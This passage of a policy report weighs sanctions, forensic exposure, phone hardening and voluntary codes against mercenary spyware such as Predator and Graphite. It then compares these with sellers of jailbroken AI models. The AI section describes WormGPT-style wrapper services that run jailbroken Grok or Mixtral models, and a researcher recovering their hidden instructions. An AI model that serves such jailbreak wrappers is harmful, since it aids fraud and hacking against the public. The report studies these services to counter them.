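The same problem arose again in September 2024. Recorded Future published its findings on the Congolese customer on 5 September, and the customer's activity stopped about two weeks later. Recorded Future attributes this to the publication, but the new sanctions came on 16 September, so the timing fits either explanation. The Angolan operator stopped at around the same time and resumed in early 2025. A third set of servers, possibly in Eastern Europe, ran only from August to November. Recorded Future suggests that the sanctions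 might have ended it, or that it was only a test.

A falling count can also mean that the servers are better hidden. Predator's web addresses used to imitate local news sites, which made them easy to link to a country. Newer ones are often pairs of random English words, and more servers now sit behind Cloudflare, a service that hides a website's real location. If Intellexa's customers ran 100 servers in both 2024 and 2025, but researchers could recognise 60 of them in 2024 and only 30 in 2025, the count would fall by half.

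This problem arose in Egypt. The country's servers stopped communicating in March 2025, according to Recorded Future, but that December Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* reported that files leaked from Intellexa suggested an Egyptian client was still active. The customer may have moved to servers that nobody had found.

In December 2025, Google warned the owners of several hundred accounts, in countries including Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Angola and Egypt, that they were likely targets of Intellexa's Predator spyware, according to Amnesty International. Google also connected Intellexa with at least 15 of the 70 zero-day exploits it had documented since 2021. That count includes years before the sanctions, so it doesn't show how many exploits Intellexa has obtained since. Still, the warnings, which don't depend on server counts,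 make it hard to argue that the sanctions put the firm out of business.

Most likely, exposure repeatedly forced Intellexa to shut down and rebuild, and sanctions made each recovery somewhat slower and more expensive. Recorded Future thinks sanctions may also push such firms to use personal devices and informal suppliers, which would make the firms easier to hack or expose.

### The Treasury lifts three sanctions

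On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three of the seven people it had sanctioned over Intellexa: Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. The Treasury had described Harpaz as a manager of the group's Greek company, and Gambazzi as the effective owner of Intellexa Limited and of Thalestris, the Irish company that held the rights to distribute Predator.

The public notice gave no explanation for the removals. According to *Treasury removes Intellexa spyware-linked trio from sanctions list*, an American official told CyberScoop that all three had petitioned for removal and had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa. This is how the system is supposed to work, because the Treasury's stated aim is to change behaviour, not to punish. People who work for a spyware firm would have less reason to leave it if they could never come off the list.

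Critics objected mainly that nobody outside the government could check the claim. Krapiva said the public deserved to know what evidence showed that the three had stopped working with Intellexa. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* could not establish whether they still held their old positions. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab feared others in the trade would conclude that the right lobbying could spare them the consequences.

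The Treasury's decision came less than four weeks after Google, Amnesty International and Recorded Future had all published evidence that Intellexa was still operating. On 10 December, staff from both parties on a Senate committee had asked for a briefing on how the firm was evading sanctions. Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) complained in February that the Treasury had acted without giving the committee a briefing or a justification, and asked for one by the end of the month.

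Eight weeks after her removal, a Greek court convicted Hamou and three others over Predator. The conviction concerns earlier conduct, so it does not contradict the claim that she has since left. But it makes the missing evidence more important, because she specialised in setting up companies that hide who is behind them.

Removing the three people from the list could also unblock companies that the Treasury never named and that were blocked only because of who owned them. In the earlier example, if the owner with 25% comes off the list, the blocked share falls from 55% to 30% and Americans may deal with the company again. The removals don't unblock Thalestris or Intellexa Limited, because the Treasury sanctioned both by name in March 2024.

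## Public exposure and technical defence

When Recorded Future published details of Predator's servers in March 2024, operators took most of them down before the US Treasury announced any sanctions. Researchers have no legal power over a spyware vendor, but they can find its attacks, warn its targets and help phone makers fix the flaws it depends on.

### How researchers uncover an attack

An investigation usually starts when someone suspects their phone has been targeted, perhaps because they received a strange link, as Ahmed Mansoor did, or a warning from Apple or WhatsApp. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* describes one case from beginning to end. On 29 April 2025, Apple warned a group of iPhone users that they had been targeted with advanced spyware. Two of them, Ciro Pellegrino of the Italian news site Fanpage and a European journalist who asked to stay anonymous, let Citizen Lab examine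 their phones.

The attack would have shown nothing on the screen, so the researchers read the phones' logs. The anonymous journalist's iPhone had repeatedly contacted one server in January and early February. Citizen Lab had already published a "fingerprint", a set of technical features that distinguishes the servers used by Paragon's Graphite from ordinary ones. The server matched this fingerprint in the same weeks, so the researchers concluded with high confidence that Graphite had infected the phone.

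The logs also contained an iMessage account that was active at about the same time, and Pellegrino's phone held traces of the same account. Spyware customers normally have their own accounts and servers, so Citizen Lab concluded that a single Paragon customer had attacked both journalists, though it could not identify the customer.

Apple told Citizen Lab that it had already fixed the flaw used in the attack. Particle.news' *Citizen Lab Finds Paragon Graphite Spyware Infected Two Journalists* gives the date of the fix.

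| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January to early February | Graphite infects the anonymous journalist's iPhone |
| 10 February | Apple releases iOS 18.3.1, which closes the flaw |
| 12 April | the customer's server is still online |
| 29 April | Apple warns the journalists |
| 12 June | Citizen Lab publishes its findings |

SecurityWeek noted that the phones were fully up to date when the attacker broke into them, so the journalists could not have protected themselves by installing updates. Apple's new version stopped the exploit on every iPhone that installed it, whichever government was attacking. If a vendor has 30 customers using the same exploit, one careless customer can cause the other 29 to lose access too. But the server in this case was still running two months later, so losing the exploit did not necessarily end the customer's operation.

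Apple released the update four months before Citizen Lab published its report. That order protects users, because anyone who learned of the flaw before Apple fixed it could have used it too. The report added evidence of who had been attacked and with whose product, but the update had already disabled the exploit.

Other investigations start from the spyware itself. Microsoft gave Citizen Lab samples of code linked to the Israeli vendor QuaDream, and Citizen Lab identified the traces the code leaves on a phone. It then found at least five victims, including journalists and opposition politicians, according to Schneier on Security's *Cyberweapons Manufacturer QuaDream Shuts Down*.

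Google can act on its analysts' findings without waiting for another company. Google's *Buying Spying* lists the teams involved, which include the developers of Android and Chrome and the Safe Browsing service. Safe Browsing warns people on more than five billion devices before they open a dangerous site, so it can protect targets even from a link whose exploit still works. Software makers have now fixed all 15 zero-days that Google connected with Intellexa, according to HEAL Security.

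### How reliable the findings are

These methods miss some infections. WhatsApp warned Fanpage's editor, Francesco Cancellato, that he was a target, but Citizen Lab could not find Paragon's Graphite spyware on his Android phone. Android logs are patchy, new entries overwrite old ones, and Paragon tries to delete its traces. Citizen Lab had cautioned that finding nothing did not prove the phone was clean, and in 2026 Italian prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked it.

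Wrongly blaming a vendor would be a more serious mistake, and vendors rarely confirm or deny anything that outsiders could check. Files leaked from Intellexa in 2025 allowed a rare test of researchers' attributions. Amnesty International found that the file names and settings listed in an internal Intellexa document from 2020 also appeared in spyware that Citizen Lab had taken from a server used in attacks on Egyptians and identified as Predator. A leaked training video showed two web addresses imitating Kazakh news sites, both of which Amnesty had already linked to Predator through internet scans. The researchers had been right in both cases, though the leaked files covered only a few of their findings.

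### From one phone to a Greek court

The Greek affair began with the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis, who discovered in March 2022 that Predator had infected his phone, according to Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology*. His iPhone showed signs of two programs that had the names of genuine Apple software but ran from a folder that Apple's software doesn't use. Citizen Lab had published the same two traces from an infected Egyptian phone in 2021. Researchers who describe an attack in one country can therefore help identify victims in another.

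Four months after Koukakis found that he had been a target, the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis found that he had been one too. The head of the Greek intelligence service and the prime minister's chief of staff, Grigoris Dimitriadis, resigned, and the European Parliament opened an inquiry, according to Politis' *Predator*. The government denied involvement.

Reporters then did much to connect the phones to companies and people. EDRi's *Predatorgate* credits the Greek outlets Reporters United and inside.story with a decisive role in uncovering the surveillance network. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, campaigns for a ban on spyware and so is not neutral, but the order of events supports this claim. The reporters also followed the hearings until the court convicted Tal Dilian and three others in February 2026, nearly four years after Koukakis's discovery.

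The affair would probably never have reached a court if Koukakis's infection had stayed secret, because he could not have complained about it. But exposure wasn't enough by itself. Researchers have also documented Pegasus attacks in Mexico and Poland, and no vendor's executive has gone to prison for them. Greek prosecutors had people they could charge, because there was an Intellexa company in Athens and a local businessman's firm had bought the spyware.

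The forensic evidence pointed to Predator, but neither it nor the trial established who was operating the spyware. The convictions may still help identify the operator. In an interview with inside.story after the verdict, Dilian said national agencies choose the targets and complained that nobody had properly investigated testimony about the Greek intelligence service. He has an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but he had reason to keep quiet about his customers until a court convicted him. The possible espionage charges may also help, because a prosecutor wants eight more people investigated.

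### Warnings from Apple and WhatsApp

Most targets can't detect spyware themselves, so they often first learn of it from a technology company's warning. Apple has sent such warnings several times a year since 2021, to users in more than 150 countries. The warnings appear on the phone's lock screen and in its settings, and arrive by email. Apple advises recipients to contact a helpline run by the digital rights group Access Now, whose staff can help secure the phone.

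Apple does not name the attacker when it warns someone, and it won't say what prompted the warning because attackers could use the information to avoid detection. Experts who help a recipient therefore have to work out what happened from the phone alone. WhatsApp also cited the risk of helping attackers avoid detection when it withheld evidence in its contempt motion against NSO, but it did link its January 2025 warnings to Paragon.

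In August 2026 Apple sent spyware warnings to users in 110 countries. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab called the number and geographic spread of people posting about them "pretty unprecedented", according to the lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026). Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware* reported that Access Now and the security company iVerify received a surge of requests for help. Apple sent another round of warnings to users in 99 countries at the end of October.

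These figures don't show whether spyware attacks have increased. Apple counts countries, not people, so a round of warnings that reaches 110 countries could involve a few hundred people or many thousands. According to Scott-Railton, Apple also made its warnings more prominent in August, so more recipients may have noticed them, posted about them and asked for help. Apple may also have become better at detecting attacks.

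A warning from Apple means that someone targeted the phone, but the attack may have failed. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researcher Costin Raiu checked several of the latest warnings and had so far seen no signs of compromise in the logs. Either the attacks had failed or the spyware had removed its traces. Attackers may also keep trying after a warning. Ragıp Soylu, Turkey bureau chief of the news outlet Middle East Eye, had received three warnings in 2026.

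### Lockdown Mode

In 2022, Apple introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk. It blocks most types of message attachment, turns off some complex web features and stops the phone from joining insecure Wi-Fi networks automatically. This leaves far fewer features for zero-click exploits to attack, so the setting can stop attacks that use flaws Apple doesn't know about, which ordinary updates can't.

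There is good evidence that Apple's Lockdown Mode protects against mercenary spyware. In March 2026 Apple said that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026). Donncha Ó Cearbhaill of Amnesty International, which has no commercial stake in the feature, had seen no evidence of one either. Citizen Lab has confirmed that the setting blocked at least two attacks, one with Pegasus and one with Predator.

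Google's researchers also found spyware that stops its attack if it detects Lockdown Mode, apparently to avoid leaving traces. This protects the phone's owner, but investigators lose the evidence that a failed attack would have left.

Apple's statement covers only the attacks the company knows about, so it would not cover a successful attack that left no trace. Few people probably use the setting, which gives vendors less reason to spend millions on getting past it than they would have if every journalist and opposition politician turned it on. For now, the setting protects people who know they are at risk and turn it on before an attack.

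### Whether exposure closed QuaDream and Variston

QuaDream told its employees in April 2023 that it would lay them off, a week after Citizen Lab and Microsoft had exposed attacks with its spyware in at least ten countries. The company's decline must have begun before the exposure, however. Calcalist's *Offensive cyber company QuaDream shutting down amidst spyware accusations* reported that it hadn't been fully active for some time and that only two people were thought to be left in the office, looking after the equipment.

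Calcalist's sources called the research the last nail in QuaDream's coffin. Israel had been restricting spyware sales under American pressure, and whole teams had left QuaDream for competitors, according to IT World Canada's *Commercial spyware-maker QuaDream to close, say reports*. The directors were trying to sell the company's intellectual property, and the exposure may mainly have made that harder.

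Hardly anyone outside the trade had heard of Variston, a spyware vendor in Barcelona, until Google's researchers linked it in 2022 to code for hacking the Chrome and Firefox browsers. A former employee said Google's report caused a "huge crisis" inside the company, according to BeBeez. Variston then struggled to keep its staff, and more than half a dozen had left by early 2024. A legal notice confirmed its liquidation in February 2025, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spyware startup Variston shuts down amid Google exposure* (2025).

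Variston declined after Google's report exposed it, and the report plausibly contributed. The company valued secrecy enough to forbid its employees to say on LinkedIn where they worked. But this account rests largely on former employees, and lost customers or a shortage of money could also have contributed without their knowing.

Larger vendors have survived far more publicity. Citizen Lab's *Paragon’s Spyware* lists ten firms whose products Citizen Lab was the first to link to abuse, starting with Gamma Group and Hacking Team in 2012. NSO, Candiru and Paragon are on the list and still trading. EDRi credits civil society with effectively shutting down Hacking Team and FinFisher, the spyware that Gamma Group sold, but Hacking Team continues as Memento Labs. Exposure seems most likely to close a small vendor that is already weak or depends on staying unknown. James Sadowski, a Google analyst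 quoted in Briefly's *Government hackers are leading the use of attributed zero-days, Google says*, says new vendors have appeared when publicity or police action has closed old ones.

### What exposure costs

People who expose spyware can face lawsuits. In July 2026 an Athens court rejected a second lawsuit by Dimitriadis, the prime minister's nephew and former aide, against a journalist who had covered the affair. *Court rejects former prime ministerial aide’s second SLAPP against Predatorgate journalist* (Simits, 2026) describes the case as a SLAPP, a lawsuit that aims to silence critics by burdening them with legal costs. Such a lawsuit can silence critics even if the court rejects it, because a small newsroom still has to pay lawyers and spend time on its defence. EDRi says that Reporters United and inside.story have faced many SLAPPs.

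Victims also have to come forward, and few do. In the Greek case, eight of the 87 targets sued Intellexa and people linked to it in July 2026, asking for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer in the case, gave an interview that November, which Dnews published under a headline about "the silence of the 87", *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026). The Greek quotation means roughly "don't press charges and we're here for you", which suggests that someone encouraged targets to stay quiet. Some may have had their own reasons for not suing, since the targets included military figures and business executives as well as journalists.

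Vendors also learn from publication what to hide. After each exposure, Intellexa's customers rebuilt Predator's servers in a form harder to recognise. Clément Lecigne of Google says that spyware makers are spending more on keeping their methods secret, according to Briefly. Vendors would take some of these precautions anyway. Intellexa's internal document, written a year before anyone publicly exposed Predator, already describes a component that deletes the spyware when an investigator might find it. It also recommends separate encryption keys for each customer, so that a breach of one doesn't affect the rest.

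A newer infection method makes spyware even harder to discover. Predator has mostly relied on the target opening a link, which a suspicious target can instead forward to researchers. Leaked Intellexa documents describe a system called Aladdin that infects a phone when it displays a malicious advertisement, which could appear on an ordinary news site. The target sees nothing suspicious and has no link to forward. Amnesty International believes that customers had this system in 2024 and expects such methods to spread.

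Attackers still send malicious links, however. In summer 2025 a human rights lawyer in Pakistan's Balochistan province received one on WhatsApp from an unknown number, and Amnesty's researchers traced the link to Predator. It was the first reported evidence of Predator in Pakistan.

### Exposing a seller of AI models

Researchers can expose an unrestricted model more easily than a spyware system, because they can usually buy it. In 2025 Vitaly Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two products sold under the WormGPT name and recovered part of the sellers' hidden instructions to each. The instructions identified one product's model as Grok and the other's as Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*.

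Finding the victims is much harder. A hacked iPhone may keep a record of the server used to attack it, but a fraudulent email normally contains no record of the model used to write it. Exposure can therefore show what a seller offers but will seldom identify the people its customers harmed. The Greek affair became a scandal because the public could see who the victims were.

The developer of the model behind a wrapper service can respond much as Apple does. The developer can close the seller's account, which affects only that seller, or change its model or filters so that the seller's jailbreak stops working. Such a change would affect every service using the same jailbreak. It also takes effect immediately, whereas an iPhone stays vulnerable until its owner installs the update.

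The seller can recover much more cheaply than a spyware vendor, though, because it needs only a new account and a new way of wording its requests, not another software flaw. ThreatDown quotes AI companies as suspecting that no model provider can currently resist every jailbreak. Fourteen months after Cato's findings about Grok, ThreatDown found that Kriminal ran on Grok. The two services may have had different owners. Neither xAI, Grok's developer at the time, nor Mistral answered CyberScoop's questions, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone closed an account in between.

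ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is resilient because it rents everything from separate suppliers. Cloudflare sees its web traffic and NowPayments sees its cryptocurrency payments, but neither sees the whole business, so shutting it down would take about a dozen separate complaints. This probably overstates the difficulty, because Grok answers most of the chats and Kriminal would have little to sell without it until it found a replacement. Finding one might not take long, because the site already sends some requests to other models, including Meta's open-weight Llama, through a service that offers many models over one connection.

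None of this works against an altered open-weight model, because its developer can't reach the downloaded copies. iPhone owners also want Apple's repairs because they would be the victims of an attack, whereas the person holding an altered model wants it to stay as it is. A library such as Hugging Face can delete its own copy after a complaint, but that only makes the model harder to find.

If someone uses an altered model to find a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can still fix the flaw, and the exploit then stops working for everyone who has it. The attacker can use the model to look for another flaw, for far less money than a team of NSO's researchers would cost. There is no equivalent fix for a fraudulent email, because it works by persuading a person.

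Publicity threatens sellers of unrestricted AI models less than it threatens spyware vendors. Variston depended on secrecy, but Abliteration trades openly, and a report on Kriminal may bring it customers. Anonymous sellers have more to lose, since a seller whose real name becomes public can expect a police investigation. The first WormGPT shut down after its seller was publicly identified, though other sellers reused the name.

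## Did the spyware market shrink?

The spyware market has probably not shrunk since 2021, although vendors have lost customers, servers, staff and sometimes their whole business. More countries have bought intrusion tools, and more American investors hold stakes in the firms that make them. In 2025, for the first time, Google traced more zero-day exploits to vendors than to governments' own hackers. These figures all have serious gaps, and none measures how many people's phones were infected.

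### What outsiders can count

The best measure would be the number of journalists, lawyers, activists and other improper targets whom governments hack each year. Nobody has that number, so researchers count other things.

| What to count | Who has figures | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| People targeted | Apple, Google and WhatsApp, from the warnings they send | attacks the company didn't detect |
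| Government customers | Britain's NCSC; researchers who trace servers | how heavily each customer uses the product, and against whom |
| Vendors and investors | the Atlantic Council | firms that leave no public record |
| Prices | leaked offers and court testimony | the discounts that buyers negotiate |
| Zero-day exploits | Google | exploits nobody found, or whose user nobody could identify |

ITPro's *UK leads international efforts to tackle 'hackers for hire'* gives official estimates from the NCSC that spyware targets thousands of people a year and that the commercial intrusion industry doubles every ten years, which is growth of about 7% a year. The harm could have grown faster or slower than the industry.

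Counts of warnings measure harm more directly, but they are hard to compare. WhatsApp found about 1,400 targets in 2019 and about 90 in January 2025. The drop may not mean progress, because the 2019 attack used NSO's spyware and the 2025 attack used Paragon's, and WhatsApp may have missed other attacks. The public would have much better data if Apple, Google and WhatsApp published how many people they warn each year.

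Intellexa asked for €680,000 in 2021 and €800,000 in 2022 for each phone a customer could spy on at the same time. The increase could be good news, if phones had become harder to break into, or bad news, if more governments wanted to buy. Two offers of different sizes from one firm aren't enough to tell which.

### Vendors and investors

The Atlantic Council's map of the market grew from 435 entities to 561 between its two editions, but its counting method made a decrease very unlikely. Graham and colleagues include firms, investors and individuals from any year since 1992. They also treated a firm as active in 2024 unless they found evidence that it had dissolved, so a vendor that stops selling but keeps its registration still counts as active. Counts also depend on definitions. Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* (2024) reports that the first edition found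 six vendors in Italy, while Citizen Lab had listed eight spyware firms there in 2023.

The number of investors on the map rose from 94 to 128, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. American investors rose from 11 to 31, more than Israel's 26 or Italy's 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. In early 2025, another American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Saito Tech, formerly Candiru, although Saito Tech had been on the Entity List for more than three years.

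These figures probably overstate the flow of new money. Fudzilla names D.E. Shaw, Millennium Management, Jane Street and Ameriprise among the new American investors, and all four invested in Cognyte, an Israeli maker of interception software. Cognyte's shares trade on Nasdaq, so a fund can become an investor by buying shares from another fund, which gives Cognyte no new capital. The American purchases of Paragon and NSO are better evidence that investors still expect the spyware trade to make money.

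### Zero-day exploits traced to vendors

Google publishes the most useful yearly data. Its security teams list the zero-day exploits they know attackers used that year, then try to work out who used each one.

| Year | Zero-days Google counted | Of these, user identified | Used by spyware vendors or their customers | Vendors' share of those identified | Zero-days in phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
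| 2023 | 97 | 58 | 24 | 41% | 17 |
| 2024 | 75 | 34 | 8 | 24% | 9 |
| 2025 | 90 | 42 | 18 | 43% | 15 |

*We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) gives the 2023 figures for vendors. The Record and Security Affairs reported those for 2024. Google later raised its totals to 100 for 2023 and 78 for 2024 as investigators discovered older attacks.

The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) attributes 18 of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to commercial vendors and 15 to state espionage groups. Some of these attributions are only likely. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) lists 15 and 12 firm attributions, so vendors lead either way. In 2023 the two groups tied at 24.

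The US Treasury's sanctions on Intellexa in March 2024 may not explain that year's low figure. The number of zero-days in phones fell by almost half that year regardless of who was using them, and both figures recovered in 2025 while the sanctions were still in force. If the sanctions caused part of the drop, the effect lasted about a year.

The recovery isn't clear evidence of growth either. Google counts each exploit in a chain separately. In 2023, four chains accounted for all eight zero-days in Apple's iOS. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that several chains found in 2025 needed three or more flaws, and that researchers recovered more complete chains than before. If vendors' customers used six chains in each of two years, with two flaws per chain in the first year and three in the second, Google's count would rise from 12 to 18 although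 customers had no more ways into a phone. The increase would even be a good sign, because each chain would have cost the vendor more.

The count may also be too low, because Google could not identify the user of 48 of the 90 exploits in 2025, and Charrier and colleagues believe that vendors have become better at hiding. On balance, the series shows that the trade had recovered to roughly its 2023 level by 2025, with no sign of lasting decline.

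### Displacement

Displacement is the movement of buyers, staff or vendors to another firm or country after a measure affects the first one. If a vendor loses 12 customers and nine of them buy elsewhere, the market has lost only three. A measure can therefore look much more successful than it is when judged by one vendor's accounts.

A measure can still do some good when most buyers move, because moving takes time. Suppose each of the nine customers needs six months to get a new system running. Over two years, the original 12 would have had 24 customer-years of spying. The three that gave up lose two years each, and the nine that moved lose half a year each:

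3 × 2 + 9 × 0.5 = 10.5 customer-years

That is 44% less spying over two years. The reduction then falls to 25%, because only the three that gave up are still missing. Measures against vendors therefore have most of their effect early, and governments have to keep repeating them.

Displacement can also make things worse, because a customer that NSO cuts off may go to a vendor that has no kill switch and never investigates complaints.

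Hacking Team shows two ways a vendor's business can survive. The company continues as Memento Labs. A former partner, the Italian firm RCS Lab, had helped to sell Hacking Team's spyware to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan as early as 2012. By 2022 RCS Lab had its own spyware, Hermit, and Graham and colleagues found the firm still in business in 2024. A reseller already knows the customers, so it is well placed to take over when its supplier gets into trouble.

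The closure of FinFisher, the German maker of the spyware in the Bahraini activists' lawsuit, is harder to judge. It removed a well-known product, but it shrank the market only if the company's engineers and customers left the trade instead of moving to competitors, as whole teams from QuaDream did.

Some vendors continue under a new name, without needing a successor. Candiru changed its name four times in nine years, according to Dark Reading. Graham and colleagues found that name changes, moves between countries and founders starting one firm after another were about as common in 2024 as before.

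### Governments as buyers and regulators

Displacement depends on willing buyers, and the buyers are governments. An interior ministry that supports strict limits on spyware may lose a tool its police want, and when a country refuses export licences, its companies lose sales. *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side*, by the Dutch think tank Clingendael, accepts that industry rules matter but argues that change has to start with the governments that buy.

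Buyers have leverage because each vendor has so few of them. NSO's figures suggest that the average deal it refused on human rights grounds was worth nearly five times the average deal it accepted. A vendor that cares only about money would therefore accept such a deal unless it expected to lose about five ordinary customers as a result. A threat to leave from one government won't change that decision, but a joint threat from ten might.

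The United States has gone furthest in using this leverage. In March 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that forbids federal agencies to use commercial spyware if it poses a significant security risk to the government, or a significant risk that foreign governments will use it improperly, such as to spy on activists and journalists. Agencies may consider whether the vendor has dealt with the risk, for instance by cancelling a contract with an abusive customer.

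The order faced a test in September 2024, when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary. Within weeks, the White House paused the contract to review whether it complied with the order. During the pause, Italy confirmed that its agencies had used Paragon's Graphite spyware against two activists. ICE lifted the pause in late August 2025, under the Trump administration.

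A defender of the contract could say that the order was working as intended, since it gives vendors a reason to drop troublesome customers to win American business, and Paragon had cut its ties with Italy. But the incentive works only if somebody checks how the American agency uses the product. In July 2026, nearly 11 months after the contract resumed, Senator Gary Peters had to ask ICE to explain why it had bought the spyware, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* (2026). Shaw (2026), in *Sen Peters Demands Answers on ICE's $2 Million Graphite Purchase*, adds that Peters asked whether ICE had used it inside the United States.

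The order is known to have delayed one contract, worth less than a third of the price of a standard Pegasus system in Europe, by almost a year. It may also have deterred other purchases that never became public.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on common rules for spyware and other commercial hacking tools. It has produced a voluntary code for states and voluntary guidelines for companies.

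The code for states dates from April 2025, and 27 countries have signed it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which represented security researchers in the talks, signatories commit to use such tools only when lawful, necessary and proportionate, to vet vendors and to control exports. The center also notes that the code doesn't prohibit governments from buying high-risk spyware or require them to tell software makers about the zero-days they buy or use.

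The guidelines for industry took longer. Britain and France opened a consultation in November 2025 (UK government, *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices*, 2025). Panagiotopoulos reports that the consultation drew 68 responses, 27 from companies, and found that firms vetted customers very unevenly. Governments finalised the guidelines on 11 November 2026. They ask companies to follow export rules, check their customers, manage risks and monitor their own compliance (Starks, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, 2026). Martin adds that they ask companies to stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, but only to "consider" remedies for victims.

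A company that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty. Britain and France expect pressure to come from governments that buy the tools and license their export, so compliance still depends on those governments. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, and 14 governments endorsed the text, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. Israel and India, where many vendors are based, had not joined the process by July 2026.

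Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Starks that campaigners had wanted mandatory kill switches, more transparency and stricter checks. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) calls for a binding, enforceable framework. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, makes a more basic objection in Panagiotopoulos's article. She thinks the process makes spyware seem normal and anticipates more of it. Recorded Future also expects clear legal frameworks to legitimise vendors and help the industry grow, though in ways that support responsible use.

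If Recorded Future is right, the process could succeed while the market grows, as long as customers who accept oversight replace those who don't. There is no sign yet that this is happening. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), published by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, cites a study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine and the Ukrainian parliament. The study found little evidence that any country had changed how it handles intrusion tools after signing the code. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven signatory countries: the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Hungary, Greece and Ireland.

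The finding about the seven countries is weak evidence of failure, because the code doesn't require anyone to expel a spyware firm. The study also came soon after the code was adopted in April 2025, and the companies behind the Accord have an interest in the matter because spyware vendors attack their products. But the lack of visible change is hard to dismiss, and the process offers no good way to refute it. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that countries are taking steps at home but that no mechanism tracks or reports them.

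According to the Accord, the same study forecasts that the market will triple by 2033. That would require growth of about 17% a year from 2026, more than twice the rate implied by the NCSC's estimate. Because this is a forecast, it can't show whether any measure has worked.

The process has had one modest effect. The security researcher Alexandra Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that drafting the code started new debates inside governments, but she doubts that a code without any accountability mechanism will have political consequences.

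### Which measures reduced harm

The ranking below orders measures by the evidence that they protected people from spyware. Harm to a vendor counts only if it probably reduced spying, so measures that cost NSO a lot of money can rank low.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixing flaws and hardening phones | no known infection of an iPhone in Lockdown Mode; one update stops an exploit for every customer | strong |
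| 2 | Exposing attacks and warning targets | operators took down most of Predator's servers | fairly strong, but the effect lasts months |
| 3 | Treasury sanctions | Intellexa seems to have rebuilt more slowly | moderate at best |
| 4 | Customer cut-offs and refused export licences | NSO's kill switch stops a customer at once | weak, because the cases are few and mostly secret |
| 5 | Court cases | prison sentences in Greece; the order protecting WhatsApp | weak on harm, strong on disclosure |
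| 6 | Entity List | NSO's debts and low sale price | weak, because most customers stayed |
| 7 | Limits on government purchases | one American contract delayed | very weak so far |
| 8 | Voluntary codes | debates inside governments | none yet |

Technical defence comes first partly because engineers can see the results of their changes. In 2022 the developers of Google's Chrome browser reported that about half of its known exploitable bugs involved a program using memory it had already released. They added a protection against this called MiraclePtr. In 2023 Google found eight zero-days in Chrome, and for the first time since it began counting, none used that mistake. Stone and colleagues also concluded that Lockdown Mode would have stopped most of the iPhone attack chains discovered that year.

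Google is judging its own work on Chrome here, but the trend continued. Browsers accounted for about a fifth of the zero-days Google counted in 2023 and less than a tenth in 2025. Vendors responded by attacking other parts of the phone, such as the software that runs its graphics chip. Better defences have made each attack more expensive, but attacks have not become rare.

Exposure ranks second because vendors rebuild and because reports often reach victims after the spyware has copied their messages. It would rank first if the ranking counted what each measure made possible, since researchers' reports led to software fixes, warnings, sanctions and the Greek trial.

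The evidence for sanctions is weaker than their reputation suggests. It consists of one vendor, a recovery that took perhaps a month longer than it might have, and a Google researcher's view that Intellexa had lost suppliers. Someone who doubts that researcher could reasonably rank sanctions equal to court cases. The order of the measures ranked fourth to sixth could also change if one more fact became public, such as where NSO's six cut-off customers went or how many licences Israel has refused.

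Limits on purchases rank low because governments have barely tried them. Buyers are the one thing a vendor can't replace by moving to another country or registering a new company. If the 27 signatories of the code for states agreed to buy only from vendors that let an independent body read their customers' logs, most vendors would have to choose between those governments and their most secretive clients.

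## Which lessons carry over to sellers of models

Spyware vendors lost customers, servers and suppliers when researchers exposed them and governments acted against them. It is tempting to expect the same pressure to work on people who sell unrestricted AI models. That expectation rests on four claims:

1. Outsiders can identify the seller.
2. The seller depends on a chokepoint, meaning a supplier or service it cannot easily do without.
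3. Pressure on the chokepoint reduces harm.
4. Buyers cannot easily go elsewhere.

All four claims hold at least partly for spyware. NSO has named executives, needs a constant supply of exploits, and sells a product that takes a government months and millions of dollars to replace. The claim that pressure reduces harm is the weakest, because there is limited evidence that sanctions and lawsuits work. If a claim fails for a seller of models, pressure on that seller might still be worthwhile, but the history of spyware would no longer be a reason to expect it to work.

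### Three products compared

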